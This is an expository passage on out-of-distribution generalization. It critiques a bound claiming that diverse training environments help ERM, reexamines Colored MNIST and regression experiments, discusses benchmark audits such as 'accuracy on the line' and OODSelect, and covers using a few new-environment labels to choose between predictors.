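Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, propose that ERM does well when the training environments differ a lot. Their first theorem assumes labels without noise. Let sᵢ be the labelling rule in environment i, E the number of environments, and α an upper limit on the KL divergence between any two of them, with α ≤ log((E − 1)/2). For any learned rule ŝ and any small ε, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

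share of environments where ŝ differs from sᵢ by at least ε ≤ 1 − σ + √(log(1/δ)/(2E)),

where σ = (α + log 2)/log(E − 1).

A second theorem, for noisy binary labels, replaces α with 2βm²/(1 − m²), where β bounds the distance between any two classifiers and m is close to 1 when there is little noise.

A larger α gives a smaller bound, which is the basis for the claim that differences help. But α is only an upper limit, so one can raise it without changing the data. If 1,001 environments have the same distribution, their divergence is zero, so α = log 500 is a valid limit, which makes σ = 1 and the bound 0.04 for δ = 0.05. Yet a classifier that always gives the wrong label is wrong in all 1,001 environments, so the theorem cannot be right as stated. The expression 1 − σ resembles the lower limit on the probability of error in Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory.

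The experiments also have a simpler explanation. Zheng and Teng first used a regression like the running example, with noise of variance 1 in the target. ERM gives the spurious feature a weight of 1/(1 + c), where c is the average variance of that feature's own noise. With three environments and variances of 1, 2 and 3, the weight is 0.33. With 30 environments and variances from 1 to 30, it is 0.06, so ERM comes closer to the causal predictor, as they found. But 30 identical environments with variance 15.5 would give the same weight, because it depends only on the average variance.

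The second experiment used two versions of Colored MNIST for training and the usual environment with reversed colours for testing. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Agreement of colour and label in training | ERM | V-REx | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 28.3 | 28.0 | 15.2 |
| 90% and 50% | 49.5 | 49.4 | 57.4 |

ERM uses only the pooled data, so training it on equal numbers of images from the second pair of environments, with 90% and 50% agreement, is equivalent to training it on a single environment with 70% agreement. Colour is then a worse guide than shape, which is right 75% of the time. In the first pair, colour is right 85% of the time on average. IRM also uses the differences between environments, and it gained far more from the second pair than ERM did.

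### Whether benchmarks contain harmful spurious features

ERM may also do well because relying on spurious features does not lower scores on the benchmarks. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where the test data have features absent from training, from correlation shift, where a feature's relation to the label changes. *Spawrious* (2023) argues that DomainBed's datasets, apart from Colored MNIST, contain no explicit spurious correlations, and offers a benchmark that controls them. Evidence from medicine fits this explanation. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), specialised methods beat ERM significantly only when an extreme spurious correlation was added and then reversed at test. Even then, they did much worse than ERM did without the added correlation.

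Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose checking benchmarks for "accuracy on the line", a common pattern in which models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the test environment. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that the pattern should be absent when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited show the pattern.

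The running example shows how a mild shift can hide ERM's reliance on the laboratory reading. Among predictors with a = 1 − b and b between 0 and 1/2, risk at a training hospital with s = 0 falls as b rises. At a test hospital with s = 1, risk still falls until b reaches 1/3, and ERM has risk 0.75 against 1 for the causal predictor. A benchmark with s = 1 would therefore rank ERM above the causal predictor. At s = 8, risk rises once b exceeds 0.1, and ERM's risk is 2.5.

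The pattern depends on the models as well as on the dataset. On a version of Colored MNIST, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found a positive correlation between training and test accuracy when few training labels were wrong and a negative one when many were. The correlation also stayed positive with noisy labels if training stopped before the models had fitted all of them.

Averaging over the test set can also hide a harmful feature. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, which searches for groups of test examples on which models with higher training accuracy do worse. In widely used benchmarks, such groups sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Groups this large are hard to dismiss, even though a search for failures will tend to find some.

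Researchers can test whether a model relies on a known feature by changing that feature directly. Zheng and Teng swapped the colours in their test images. For models trained on the environments with 90% and 50% agreement, the swap changed accuracy by 27 points with ERM and 10 points with IRM, so the ERM model relied more on colour.

These checks can show that a benchmark is unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features, but not that ERM is the wrong choice for the application behind it. If researchers discarded every dataset on which ERM does well, the remaining ones would favour specialised methods by construction. A better approach is to look for datasets in which a real-world event changed a correlation. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests natural interventions such as a pandemic.

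### A few labels from the new environment

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why invariance methods often perform worse than ERM. The training environments usually do not determine which features are invariant, and even correctly identified invariant features may predict poorly in a particular new environment. Labelled examples from that environment can help with both problems.

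In their example, doctors want to predict skin cancer in a new population. Genetic predisposition and sun exposure are causes with a stable relation to the disease, but one symptom's relation to it may have changed. The doctors can train one predictor with the symptom and one without it on plentiful old data, then use data from a few new patients to choose between them.

For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that reliably matching the best candidate requires on the order of log(number of candidates)/Δ new labels, where Δ is the smallest gap in test risk between the best candidate and any other. This assumes ample training data and a limited shift in the features. No algorithm can reliably match the best candidate with fewer labels. Ordinary cross-validation may need on the order of 1/Δ² labels, so they use a more careful selection procedure.

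Suppose the candidates in the running example are the causal predictor and ERM trained at s = 0. The gap in risk is 2 at a hospital with s = 10 and 0.1 at one with s = 2.4, so the second hospital needs about 20 times as many labelled patients to choose correctly. However, a wrong choice there raises the risk by only 0.1.
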